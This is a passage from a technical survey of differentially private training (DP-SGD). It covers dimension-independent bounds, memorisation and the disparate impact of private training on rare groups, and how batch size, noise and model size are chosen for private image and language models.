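The privacy term in the convex rate grows with √d, so the bound gets worse as models get larger. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) show in *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* that the term need not grow with d if the gradients lie mostly in a few directions.

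Their condition, restricted Lipschitz continuity, asks how much of the gradient remains after removing its part in the best k directions. Let G_k be the largest length that can remain, so G₀ is the limit on the whole gradient. The analysis can then choose k freely. The noise in the k main directions costs about √(k·ln(1/δ))/(εn), and ignoring the other directions costs an amount that depends on how fast G_k falls. If G_k ≤ G₀·k^(−c) for some c above ½, the best choice of k turns the privacy term into

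( √ln(1/δ) / (εn) )^(2c/(1+2c))

The term no longer depends on the number of parameters. For c = 1, ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and a million records, it is about 0.00023, even for a model with a billion parameters. The parameter-dependent term would have that value for a model with about 4,400 parameters.

The data requirement no longer depends on d, but the number of steps in the theorem still does. The theorem also covers only convex losses and lets the parameters take any value. The lower bound's worst-case datasets confine the parameters to a fixed region, so the two results don't conflict.

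Li and colleagues tested the idea on a convex problem, a private version of the geometric median, with 10,000 records and ε = 2. The loss grew with the dimension when all directions mattered equally, but stayed nearly constant when later directions mattered progressively less. In these tests G_k fell more slowly than the theorem requires, so the condition c > ½ may be stricter than necessary.

They also fine-tuned about 7 million parameters of DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, to judge whether film reviews were positive. Accuracy was about 90% at ε = 8 and 92% without privacy. They then collected the average clipped gradient from each of 2,000 updates, before noise was added, and found the directions in which these gradients were largest. When they retrained the model using only the part of each gradient in the top 100 directions, it recovered the original accuracy, although DP-SGD still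 added noise in all 7 million directions.

This result helps explain why private fine-tuning can work with so many parameters, and it fits the earlier finding that total curvature matters more than d. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully validate their condition. The condition limits the gradient at every possible setting of the parameters, while the experiment sampled only one training path. Also, 2,000 gradients can span at most 2,000 directions, so some concentration was certain.

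### What the convex theory leaves open for neural networks

A neural network's loss isn't convex, so the rate for convex losses doesn't guarantee that DP-SGD gets close to the best network, however many records it trains on.

*Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a weaker guarantee from 2017 for smooth non-convex losses, which also has the form √(d·ln(1/δ))/(εn). It bounds the squared length of the gradient, so it guarantees only that training reaches a point where the loss is nearly flat, though it may still be high.

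The convex lower bound also applies to any guarantee that covers all losses, because such a guarantee must cover the convex ones. But a particular network on a particular dataset may still need far less data than its parameter count suggests, as the fine-tuning experiment indicates. The formula also can't be converted into accuracy, because its unit includes a radius that nobody knows for a neural network.

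### Noise and overfitting

The noise may also help a model learn the distribution by keeping it from memorising the sample. The digit-recognition network from the earlier examples had only a small gap between training and test accuracy under DP-SGD. Without privacy, the gap widened as training went on.

Differential privacy itself limits this gap. If replacing one record barely changes the model, the model can't do much better on that record when it is in the training set than when it isn't. For neighbours that differ by replacement, the inequality gives

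expected test error ≤ e^ε · expected training error + δ

At ε = 1, a training error of 5% allows a test error of up to about 14%. At ε = 8, the limit is far above 100%, so it can't explain small gaps between training and test error at the values of ε that many trainers use.

Clipping and short training may do more than noise to limit overfitting. In the 2019 paper by Bassily and colleagues, the bound on the gap between training and population loss grows with the learning rate and the number of steps, shrinks with n, and doesn't contain σ. The proof compares two runs that use the same noise, which cancels, so the protection against overfitting there comes from limiting each record's gradient and the total distance the parameters travel.

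A model with a small gap between its performance on training data and new data can still be worse overall. The private digit network performed nearly as well on new images as on its training images, but it did worse on both than the ordinary network.

Shi and colleagues prove that noise can also sometimes raise test accuracy. In their model, each record consists of a fixed signal vector, whose sign gives the label, and a random vector unrelated to the label. A two-layer convolutional network predicts the label. Its activation function, which turns each filter's input into an output, is almost flat near zero and linear above a threshold.

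Ordinary gradient descent starts with small weights, where the activation is nearly flat, so it learns the signal very slowly. The random vectors are longer, so the network memorises them first. Its training loss approaches zero, but its test error stays at at least 11%. The noise in private gradient descent pushes some filters over the threshold, where they respond fully to the signal. If training stops early enough, the test error is at most 1%.

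The theorem applies only when the signal is weak enough for ordinary training to fail but strong enough for noisy training to succeed, and when there are many more dimensions than records. With 100 filters per class and 1,000 records, there would have to be at least 10¹⁴ dimensions. The algorithm computes the gradient over the full dataset without clipping, so it isn't quite DP-SGD.

Shi and colleagues also ran a simulation with 100 filters, 1,000 records and only 2,000 dimensions, well outside the theorem's conditions. These are the approximate test accuracies as the random part of each record grew:

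| Standard deviation of the random part | Ordinary gradient descent | With added noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 95% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 95% |

The added noise in these runs was weak. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the paper's privacy formula gives ε ≈ 10 after ten steps and ε ≈ 42 after 100 for the last row.

The result is consistent with the lower bound. The bound compares private learning with the best possible parameters, while Shi and colleagues compare it with one ordinary method that fails on this task. Someone who doesn't need privacy could add the same noise or try larger initial weights. A privacy requirement only removes options, so it can't improve on the best non-private method, though it may lead someone to a better method than the usual one.

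### What more data can and cannot fix

At a fixed ε and a fixed number of parameters, both terms of the convex rate shrink to zero as the number of records, n, grows. So for convex learning with bounded gradients, private training can still approach the best population loss, but it needs more records than non-private training to get equally close. A hospital that has only its existing archive can't add records, so at its ε some excess loss may remain however long it trains.

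If the model grows with the dataset, the privacy term still goes to zero as long as d grows more slowly than n², ignoring the logarithm.

Clipping can prevent training from converging to the correct solution, however much data is used. In the earlier three-record example, clipping at C = 1 moved the solution from 1 to about −2.5. Drawing a million records in the same proportions would remove nearly all the effect of the noise, but the solution would stay at about −2.5. Raising C to 8 would fix this, because no gradient at the correct solution is longer than 8. It would also make the noise eight times larger, but eight times as many records would offset that at the same ε.

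## Which examples and groups are learned least well

The convex theory describes loss averaged over the whole distribution, which can be low even if the model fails on a small part of it. DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise in every direction, but the summed gradient is larger for patterns that many records share. The sum for a pattern found in only a few records can be smaller than the noise.

### A common and a rare pattern in one batch

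In the digit-recognition example with 60,000 records, B = 600 and σ = 4, suppose that 6,000 records share a common pattern and 100 share a rare one. Suppose also that the two patterns have perpendicular gradients and that clipping reduces every gradient to length C.

An average batch includes 60 records with the common pattern and one with the rare pattern. In units of C, their gradients sum to 60 and 1, and the noise along each direction has a standard deviation of 4. If the noise draws are 3 and −3, the noisy sums are 63 and −2, so the step is 5% too long for the common pattern and goes the wrong way for the rare one. Noise reverses the rare pattern's step about 40% of the time and almost never reverses the common pattern's.

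Repeated steps help both patterns. If the gradients keep their directions, a pattern in m records builds up a signal of mqT over T steps, while the noise builds up to σ√T. The ratio of signal to noise is

m · q√T / σ

| Records with the pattern | Average number per batch | Ratio after one step | Ratio after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 60 | 15 | 1,500 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.25 | 25 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.25 |

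The factor q√T/σ is approximately the μ of the whole run. An attacker looking for a record works with the same signal and noise as training does, so a guarantee that hides the record also hides any pattern found only in that record. At a fixed μ, a longer run or a larger batch doesn't change this signal-to-noise ratio. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) derives a similar limit for long runs, in which a group's size caps its contribution to each step, whatever the sampling rate.

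### Why accuracy can depend on single records

A pattern that appears only once may seem unimportant. But Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a model may have to memorise many single records to be as accurate as possible. The argument has five steps:

1. Each class is a mixture of subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for example, differ in species, angle and background.
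2. The frequencies of these subpopulations have a long tail. Most subpopulations are rare, but together the rare ones make up a substantial part of the data.
3. A model often can't predict the label for a subpopulation unless the training set includes an example of it.
4. Many subpopulations appear exactly once in a sample of n records. Memorising that one example is almost useless if the subpopulation's frequency is far below 1/n. If the frequency is around 1/n, memorising it lowers the model's error by about 1/n, because it helps with new records from the same subpopulation.
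5. A single example doesn't show how common its subpopulation is. To get the useful cases right, the model has to memorise the useless ones too.

Feldman proves that each of these single examples that the model gets wrong raises its expected error by a fixed amount, equal to the average frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared once. One calculation uses 50,000 records and 50,000 subpopulations, with the i-th most common subpopulation having a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the records are then the only ones from their subpopulation. With ten equally common classes, a model that doesn't memorise these records has an error about 7 percentage points above the best possible error of 15%.

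Feldman measures memorisation by comparing the probability that the model predicts a record's label correctly when the training set includes the record with the probability when it doesn't. Differential privacy limits how much these probabilities can differ, so it directly limits memorisation. If the model is correct 10% of the time without the record, the privacy inequality, ignoring δ, allows at most 27% with it at ε = 1, but sets no limit once ε is above 2.3. The trade-off curve for Gaussian noise gives tighter limits at δ = 10⁻⁵, about 16% at ε = 1 and 51% at ε = 6, so even at ε = 6 the model would get at least about half of these labels wrong.

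The limit loosens quickly when a subpopulation has several records, because the guarantee for a set of records weakens as the set grows. The cost of privacy therefore depends on how much data a group has and how varied it is. Feldman calculates the cost of capping memorisation at 0.5 in a ten-class problem:

| Subpopulations | Records | Best possible error | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
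| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

If these were groups in one dataset, the smaller group and the more varied group would each lose at least twice as much accuracy as the group in the top row.

The third step of the argument is weaker for a pre-trained model, which may have already learned to recognise a rare bird from public images. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports experimental support for the theory in images and text, but also that it is unclear how well the theory applies to typical datasets.

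*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* also links rarity to memorisation, using an experiment on coloured digits in which a minority of each class has the less common colour. An audit gave a lower bound on ε of 1.145 for a minority test record and 0.043 for a majority one. The paper's defence filters out training records to reduce leakage, but it removed minority records more often and lowered accuracy more for those groups.

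### Measured losses

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, were the first to show this unequal loss of accuracy in DP-SGD. In MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they cut the number of training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500, leaving about 6,000 images of each other digit. Training for 60 epochs with σ = 0.8, C = 1 and B = 256 gave ε = 6.23 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

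| Training | Accuracy on 8 | Accuracy on 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping or noise | 97% | 99% |
| DP-SGD | 77% | 98% |

Clipping alone lowered accuracy on the 8s to 93%, and so did noise alone. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that, without clipping, the gradients of the only two or three 8s in each batch were large enough to outweigh the noise. With both clipping and noise, the average gradient for the 8s still had a length of about 110 at the end of training, before clipping reduced each example's gradient to a length of at most 1. Training for longer didn't close the gap.

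Noise is probably only part of the explanation. By the formula above, a pattern that all 500 images shared would accumulate a signal more than 300 times the noise. But 8s vary, and some resemble few other images. Clipping also limits how far a few badly classified 8s can pull the model against thousands of other digits, much as it moved the solution away from the outlying record in the earlier three-record example.

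Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar losses for darker-skinned faces, which made up 500 of 30,000 training images, and for tweets in African-American English, which made up 1,000 of 61,000. Group size wasn't the only factor, since a model trained to classify species did well on reptiles even though they were relatively rare in the data. *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* (2022), a survey, likewise concludes that group size may not be the main cause, and points to large input values and records near the boundary between classes. Esipova, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, attribute most of the unfairness to clipping, which changes the direction of the average gradient.

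*Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) tested DP-SGD on six datasets at ε = 5 and found that it significantly widened the accuracy gap between groups or classes on four. Results differed on other performance measures, so a wider gap on one measure doesn't imply a wider gap on another.

De Oliveira and colleagues had earlier suggested that the problem comes mainly from reusing settings tuned for non-private training. Demelius and colleagues tuned the private models directly, which narrowed the accuracy gap on three datasets but removed the effect of privacy on only one. They also tested a remedy from Esipova and colleagues that scales all gradients by the same factor, as Bu, Wang and Long did in their BERT experiment. After tuning, this method had a smaller accuracy gap than DP-SGD on two of the six datasets.

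Chilukoti, Hossen and colleagues (2023) modified this remedy in *DP-SGD-Global-Adapt-V2-S* by lowering the noise multiplier and a clipping threshold in steps during training. On unbalanced MNIST at ε = 1, they report that the difference between groups in accuracy lost to private training fell by 90%.

Private training doesn't always widen performance gaps between groups. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* fine-tuned a network with 72 million parameters on chest X-rays at ε = 8. It measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores an X-ray with a condition higher than one without it. AUC differed across age, sex and race groups about as much as in non-private models. The paper cautions that this may hold only when groups are above some minimum size. In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026), by contrast, private training reduced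 accuracy to near zero for some small groups, while majority groups kept theirs.

### When a private network can learn a shared signal

Recent theoretical papers analyze what a small network learns during private training on artificial data like that of Shi and colleagues, where each record has a signal and a random part.

Ding, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective*, study a two-layer convolutional network whose activation function raises positive inputs to a power r > 2. They train it on the full dataset with noisy gradients but no clipping. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the length of the signal divided by the length of the random part. The network learns the signal if both of these quantities are large enough, ignoring logarithms:

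SNR · n · ε and SNR^r · n

Without privacy, only SNR^r · n matters. With privacy, SNR · n · ε is the limiting quantity when ε is below SNR^(r−1), ignoring constants. For r = 3 and an SNR of 0.6, that threshold is 0.36. Below it, compensating for a halved ε requires twice as many records or twice the SNR.

A simulation with r = 3 fits this prediction. At an SNR of 0.6, private training at ε = 5 and ε = 1 closely followed non-private training. At ε = 0.2, the network no longer learned the signal more than it memorised the random parts, but raising the SNR to 3 fixed this. At an SNR of 0.2, the network memorised the random parts with or without privacy.

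Ding and colleagues also prove that when the signal is so weak that non-private training memorises the random parts instead, private training does the same unless ε is very small. The test error then stays at 10% or more. They state that this holds for any n and ε, but the theorem requires SNR^r · n to be small, so it no longer applies once there are enough records.

This seems to conflict with the proof by Shi and colleagues that noise can help a network find a weak signal. The two theorems assume different activation functions and starting weights, so neither shows what noise does in larger networks. Ding and colleagues also don't clip gradients, so their privacy guarantee depends on the gradients staying bounded. They prove this only for their artificial data, and only with high probability.

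### The feature-to-noise ratio

Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, include clipping and give each of two classes a common feature and a rare one. Their feature-to-noise ratio (FNR) is the length of a feature divided by the standard deviation of the noise on the averaged gradient. For each feature, their upper bound on test loss has a term that shrinks with training, a term for sampling error and a privacy term proportional to

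1 / (Λ · γ · FNR)

Here γ is the share of training records with the feature, and Λ is a factor that shrinks as clipping gets stronger. All else equal, the privacy term is ten times larger for a feature in 1% of the records than for one in 10%. At a fixed ε, it also grows as √T. A group with a higher upper bound doesn't necessarily do worse, but Xu and Chen also prove a lower bound on expected loss whose privacy term grows as the share or the FNR falls.

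In Xu and Chen's simulation with 450 records, more noise generally raised the loss and widened the differences between groups. They then trained on real images at ε = 3, shrinking the object in each image by adding a border and resizing. With the largest border, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% on MNIST and from 58% to 46% on CIFAR-10. These drops are weak evidence about the effect of privacy, since smaller objects are probably harder to recognise without noise too.

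They also tested whether pre-training helps when the private data differs from the pre-training data. A network pre-trained on upright CIFAR-10 images reached 91% accuracy after private fine-tuning on upright images, but only 37% when the private images were rotated by 67.5 degrees. However, the successful X-ray models started from a network pre-trained on ordinary photographs, so pre-training can help even when the subject changes a lot. Xu and Chen note that larger networks may learn in more complex ways than their two-layer model.

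### Shared signals and memorised details

*Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to Feldman's setting. In its model, the records of a class share a signal, and their random parts also have a structure specific to that class. Memorising the random part of one record can therefore help classify another.

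The theorem covers a two-layer network trained with standard DP-SGD. The network can classify a new record correctly from its shared signal or from the similarity of its random part to memorised ones. Clipping shrinks the updates that build up memorisation, and noise disrupts them further. In the bounds on test error, the noise term for memorised details contains a factor of about √d, where d is the number of dimensions in a record. This factor is about 32 when d is 1,000. The corresponding term for the shared signal has only a small logarithmic factor.

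In a test at ε = 8 on artificial data with 500 training records, the weights of a network trained without privacy aligned about equally with the signal and the random parts. With DP-SGD, alignment with the random parts was much lower than with the signal and became negative. The private network was nearly as accurate as possible when the signal was strong, but its accuracy fell sharply when the signal was weak, even where the non-private network did well by memorising details.

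Zhang and colleagues also ranked MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images by how much each added to the variation within its class. Non-private models did about equally well on typical and atypical images, but private models did much worse on the atypical ones. The experiments used a single learning rate and 20 epochs, so better tuning might narrow this gap.

The theorem is harder to apply to large networks because it requires the number of filters to grow at least in proportion to the number of training records, which is unrealistic for a dataset of millions of records. It also compares upper bounds on error, so the larger bound for atypical records doesn't prove that their actual error is higher.

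## Choosing noise, batch size and training length at a fixed epsilon

For a given ε and δ, the accountant computes the smallest σ allowed by the chosen batch size and number of steps. Two runs with the same ε but different σ therefore also differ in batch size or number of steps, and the run with the larger σ is often better.

Gaponov and colleagues calculated the σ that a small image classifier needs for 80 epochs on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8:

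| Batch size | Steps | σ | σ/B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 62,500 | 0.58 | 0.0091 |
| 256 | 15,625 | 0.74 | 0.0029 |
| 1,024 | 3,906 | 1.07 | 0.0010 |
| 5,000 | 800 | 1.98 | 0.00040 |
| 10,000 | 400 | 2.70 | 0.00027 |
| 25,000 | 160 | 4.14 | 0.00017 |

The test loss was lowest at batch sizes of 5,000 to 10,000. At those sizes, σ is more than three times its value at a batch size of 64, but the noise-batch ratio is more than 20 times smaller. At 25,000 the ratio is smaller still, but the model gets only 160 updates and ends with a higher loss.

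### Early experiments on handwritten digits

Abadi and colleagues trained their digit-recognition network at three noise levels, with batches of 600 images and δ = 10⁻⁵:

| σ | ε | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 90% |
| 4 | 2 | 95% |
| 2 | 8 | 97% |

The runs in the table differ in length as well as noise, so the better results can't be attributed to lower noise alone. At these noise levels, halving σ on its own roughly doubles ε. In the table ε quadruples each time σ halves, so the less private runs also took more steps. On CIFAR-10, Abadi and colleagues used σ = 6 throughout and reached 67%, 70% and 73% accuracy at ε = 2, 4 and 8, so the differences in ε came only from batch size and training length.

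In a separate series of digit runs, Abadi and colleagues held ε at 2 and stopped each run when it had used up the privacy budget, so more noise allowed more epochs. By the square-root rule, σ = 8 allows about four times as many steps as σ = 4. The choice of σ had a large effect on accuracy in these runs.

They also found that the best batch size was roughly √n, which is about 245 for 60,000 images and far below what later researchers recommend. One reason may be that they kept σ at 4 while varying the batch size. With σ and ε both fixed, doubling the batch size cuts the number of steps to a quarter and halves the number of epochs. Later studies usually let σ rise with the batch size instead.

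### Why large batches help

How much a larger batch helps depends on the size of σ. Gaponov and colleagues describe two regimes for a fixed number of epochs.

When σ is above about 1, the square-root rule holds and σ grows as √B. The noise on the averaged gradient then falls as 1/√B, so doubling the batch reduces it by about 29%.

When σ is below about 1, it hardly changes with the batch size B, because hiding a record that appears in even one batch takes a minimum amount of noise. Doubling the batch therefore nearly halves the noise in the averaged gradient, which is proportional to σ/B. Gaponov and colleagues trained a language model on 586,000 text sequences for one epoch at ε = 8. Raising the batch size from 128 to 16,384, a factor of 128, increased σ only from 0.40 to 0.60, so σ/B fell by a factor of 85.

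The error from drawing a random batch also shrinks as 1/√B, in both private and ordinary training. But the privacy noise in these experiments was typically at least 26 times as large as the sampling error, and often more than 100 times. A large batch therefore helps a private run much more than an ordinary one.

If the trainer fixes the number of steps instead of epochs, a larger batch stops helping once σ is above about 1 and only adds computation.

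In experiments on two tasks, the best batch sizes were those that made the length of the noise vector roughly equal to the clipping norm. The ratio of the two was 0.4 to 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 to 2.4 on text. Gaponov and colleagues point out that their convergence theorem doesn't cover these settings.

They were mainly interested in Muon, an optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a unit and gives the update equal strength in all of the matrix's main directions. Without privacy, Muon beat Adam and SGD on text at every batch size. With privacy, the best optimiser depended on the batch size: Muon up to 256, Adam from 512 to 2,048, and Scion, a relative of Muon, from 4,096. Adam reached the lowest private loss, 6.33, at a batch size of 1,024, but the four optimisers were within 0.25 of one another when each used its own best batch size. These are single runs, so the smaller differences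 may be due to chance.

### Total noise and cheap trials

Large batches make each training run expensive, which leaves little room for tuning. Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles (2022), in *TAN Without a Burn*, offer a way round this that starts from a single quantity, the total amount of noise:

√2 · σ / (q√T)

Up to the constant √2, this is the accumulated noise divided by the accumulated signal from one record. When σ is above about 2, ε depends only on this ratio and δ. For example, doubling the batch size and quartering the number of steps then leaves ε unchanged.

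This stops working below σ ≈ 2 because ε rises steeply as σ gets small, which Sander and colleagues call the privacy wall. The next table shows this rise for 10,000 steps at δ = 10⁻⁵, using the limit formula for μ. Batch size and σ both double from row to row, so the total amount of noise stays the same.

| q | σ | ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 57 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 14 |
| 0.04 | 2 | 10.8 |
| 0.08 | 4 | 10.2 |

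The formula overstates the first value, but the pattern is the same. All four runs have the same noise on the averaged gradient, so they should train about equally well. Sander and colleagues therefore advise doubling B and σ together while σ is below 2. When σ is above 4, halving both saves half the computation and barely changes ε. They argue that this explains why many successful private models have σ between 2 and 4.

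The same reasoning allows trials that take less computation. Sander and colleagues wanted to train an image classifier on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, with a batch size of 16,384 and σ = 2.5. For the trials, they divided both numbers by 128, giving a batch size of 128 and σ ≈ 0.02. This keeps the noise on the average gradient the same with 1/128 of the computation. A full-size run took four days on 32 graphics processors, while a trial took less than a day on one.

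They tuned the learning rate, data augmentation and weight averaging in such trials. The best settings were the same at every trial batch size, from 128 to 1,024. A full-size run with these settings reached 36.1% accuracy at ε = 8.

They then used trials to choose the number of steps, adjusting the batch size to keep the total noise constant:

| Steps | Change in trial accuracy |
|---|---|
| 9,000 | −6.2 points |
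| 18,000 | +1.3 points |
| 72,000 | baseline |
| 288,000 | −1.9 points |

At a fixed ε, training for too few or too many steps lowered accuracy. The full-size run, with 18,000 steps and a batch size of 32,768, reached 39.2% accuracy, a larger gain than the trials had predicted.

The trials have almost no privacy protection because they add so little noise (σ ≈ 0.02). Sander and colleagues followed common practice and left the trials out of the reported ε. They suggest tuning on a similar public dataset where one exists, and acknowledge that the method is unusable if nobody is allowed to train a non-private model on the sensitive data.

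### Where the noise-batch ratio falls short

On ImageNet, Sander and colleagues found that accuracy fell slowly as the batch grew, even with the noise-batch ratio and number of steps held fixed. If only the ratio mattered for a given number of steps, the final loss would be the same at every batch size, or slightly lower with larger batches because they have less sampling error.

McKenna and colleagues saw the same effect in a small language model. At a noise-batch ratio of 2⁻¹⁵, the final loss was 3.59 with a batch size of 128 and 4.06 with 8,192. Tuning the learning rate didn't remove the difference, which also appeared in a separate training program, so a software bug is unlikely. In a larger model, the effect appeared only at the highest noise level tested.

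Sander and colleagues suggest that the randomness of small batches helps training, as it sometimes does without privacy. McKenna and colleagues say they have no good explanation. Small batches also lowered the loss on records the model had already seen, so better generalisation can't fully explain the benefit. A trainer who relies on small-batch trials may somewhat overestimate how well the full-size run will do.

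Under DP-SGD, a learning rate tuned on a smaller model may not suit the full-size one. Without privacy, a method called μP lets a trainer transfer the learning rate from a narrow network to a wide one. Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, show why this fails under DP-SGD. They measure each layer's update by the most it can stretch any input. A batch's clipped gradient acts mainly in a few directions, so its size by this measure doesn't depend on the layer's width, but the noise acts in all directions and grows as the square root of the width.

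A network 16 times wider than the trial network therefore has four times as much noise relative to the signal. Changing the learning rate can't correct this, because it scales noise and signal alike. Wang and colleagues match the noise-to-signal ratio layer by layer, which in this example means training the narrow network with four times the noise-batch ratio. Input and output layers don't widen with the rest of the network, so their clipping needs adjusting separately. In tests that included GPT-2 and an image transformer, learning rates transferred this way worked at least as well as rates tuned directly on the wide networks.

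### What larger batches and better tuning achieved on images

The ImageNet run built on work from earlier in 2022. De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, combined large batches, careful tuning and several changes to the training recipe. On CIFAR-10 without other data, they reached these accuracies:

| ε | Accuracy |
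|---|---|
| 1 | 56.8% |
| 2 | 65.9% |
| 4 | 73.5% |
| 8 | 81.4% |

The previous best result near ε = 8 was 71.7%. Abadi and colleagues had reached 73% at ε = 8 six years earlier, but they used layers trained on a second image dataset.

De and colleagues also describe how the best settings depend on one another. Each combination of batch size and ε has a best number of steps. Larger batches improve accuracy, but beyond a certain size they need more epochs to do so. The best learning rate grows in proportion to the batch size while batches are small and then levels off.

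Others soon improved on these results. Klause and colleagues added their own method of normalising the network's activations and reached 82.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. On ImageNet, De and colleagues had reached 32.4% at ε = 8, which Sander and colleagues raised to 39.2%. Because σ, batch size and training recipe all changed between these studies, the gains can't be credited to batch size alone.

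### A replication study

Morsbach, Reubold and Strufe, in *R+R*, tested the usual advice on DP-SGD settings and could not confirm much of it. They trained models with 3,822 random combinations of batch size, number of epochs, learning rate and clipping norm, on six datasets of images or text. For each combination they calculated the σ that met a target ε of 3, 5 or 7.5. A statistical model then estimated how much of the variation in accuracy each setting explained:

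| Setting | Simple images | Harder images | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 23% | 23% | 28% |
| Clipping norm | 24% | 24% | 23% |
| Learning rate and clipping norm together | 59% | 60% | 60% |
| Batch size | 0.4% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| Number of epochs | 2.6% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Morsbach and colleagues found that the best batch size varied by model. Some image models did best with small batches and others with large ones, and one type of text model did better with small ones. The common claims that larger batches are better and that batch size is the most important setting did not hold in general. Training for more epochs helped on images, up to about 300 epochs for the simple datasets and 175 for the harder ones, but made almost no difference on text. The study found no evidence that large batches should be paired with few epochs.

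Gaponov and colleagues, by contrast, call batch size the dominant setting. They tuned the learning rate and momentum for each batch size and compared only the best runs. Morsbach and colleagues let the learning rate and the clipping norm range from 0.00001 to 10, so much of the variation in their results came from runs with step sizes that were far too small or too large. Their results therefore show which settings matter most when all are chosen at random, and batch size may still matter a great deal once the learning rate is right.

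The replication study also drew batch sizes uniformly from 16 up to the whole dataset. On CIFAR-10, only about 2% of these batches have fewer than 1,000 images, and 10% have fewer than 5,000. Most of the fall in noise in the CIFAR-10 table above happens below 5,000, so the study had few runs in the range where a larger batch should help most. It is stronger evidence against enlarging batches that are already large than against the advice to avoid small ones.

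The study confirmed that the learning rate η and the clipping norm C need tuning together. On images, the settings with high accuracy lay along a line of constant ηC, as expected when clipping shortens most gradients. On text, the pattern was only partly visible. De and colleagues avoid the need for joint tuning by dividing the clipped gradients by C, so that η alone sets the step size.

### Scaling laws for private language models

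For language models, the trainer also has to choose the model size. A scaling law predicts the loss from model size, data and computation, so the trainer can choose all three before an expensive run. McKenna and colleagues derived a scaling law for private training.

They trained BERT models, which learn to fill in missing words, with between 4.5 million and 778 million parameters. Each run used DP-Adam with a batch size of 1,024 for up to 128,000 steps. They tried 18 noise-batch ratios, from 2⁻²³ to 2⁻⁶, and a setting with no noise, with up to three learning rates for each.

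These runs had no target ε. McKenna and colleagues used them to predict the loss for a given ε, dataset size, batch size and number of steps. They calculated the noise-batch ratio those settings require, then looked up the loss at that ratio, interpolating between runs where necessary. One set of runs could therefore cover many privacy levels and dataset sizes.

For a given model and noise level, the loss after T steps roughly follows

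L = E + A / T^α

where E, A and α are fitted constants. E is the level at which the loss would settle after unlimited training, which corresponds to the error floor. The effect of noise has no such simple form. On logarithmic scales, the loss follows an S-shaped curve as the noise-batch ratio rises: it changes little at first, then climbs steeply, then flattens out once the model is learning very little.

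### Why the best private model is smaller

The computation for a training run is approximately

6 · d · B · S · T

operations, where S is the number of tokens per sequence, 512 in this study. With a fixed amount of computation, a larger model leaves less for the batch size and the number of steps. McKenna and colleagues compared three ways of spending 10¹⁹ operations on a dataset of ten million sequences:

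| Parameters | Steps | Batch size |
|---|---|---|
| 335 million | 7,500 | 1,295 |
| 41 million | 5,000 | 15,879 |
| 4.5 million | 2,500 | 283,061 |

The first row is close to what scaling laws for ordinary training recommend, but it gave poor results at most values of ε because its small batch leaves too much noise in the average gradient. The third row is what a privacy specialist might choose. The best combination for each ε matched the best of the three rows with a fifth of the computation.

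The best private model typically had at most a tenth as many parameters as the best non-private one. With 10²² operations, it had about 100 million parameters instead of 10 billion. Many combinations of settings came close to the best loss, so a trainer doesn't have to find the exact optimum.

Noise might also harm larger models more, since it is added to more dimensions. This effect is weak in one formula that McKenna and colleagues fitted to their results. The part of the loss due to noise grows by about 17% when the model is ten times larger, whereas the worst-case theory's factor of √d would more than triple it. The preference for small models therefore seems to come mostly from the compute that large batches require. McKenna and colleagues used interpolation for their main results because the formula was less principled, so the 17% is only a rough guide.

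A smaller model also sees far more text per parameter. The usual recommendation without privacy is about 20 training tokens per parameter. For ε between 1 and 10, McKenna and colleagues typically found the best ratio to be between 1,000 and 100,000. Even at ε = 1,000, which guarantees almost no privacy, the best ratio behaved more as it did at ε = 1 than as it does in ordinary training.

Gaponov and colleagues used about 20 tokens per parameter in their text experiments, both with and without privacy. That may be one reason their best private loss was 6.33, while Muon without privacy reached 4.10 at the same batch size.

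### When more computation stops helping

Without privacy, more computation keeps lowering the loss over a very wide range. With a fixed dataset and ε, it helps only up to a point. These are some of the points that McKenna and colleagues calculated, with the best settings at each:

| Sequences | ε | Operations | Loss | Parameters | Steps | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4 | 8.8 × 10¹⁸ | 4.62 | 19 million | 6,500 | 23,000 |
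| 10 million | 1 | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ | 3.73 | 17 million | 9,600 | 78,000 |
| 10 million | 4 | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 2.81 | 49 million | 11,000 | 220,000 |
| 100 million | 1 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 2.26 | 130 million | 58,000 | 220,000 |
| 100 million | 4 | 4.4 × 10²² | 1.66 | 330 million | 49,000 | 880,000 |

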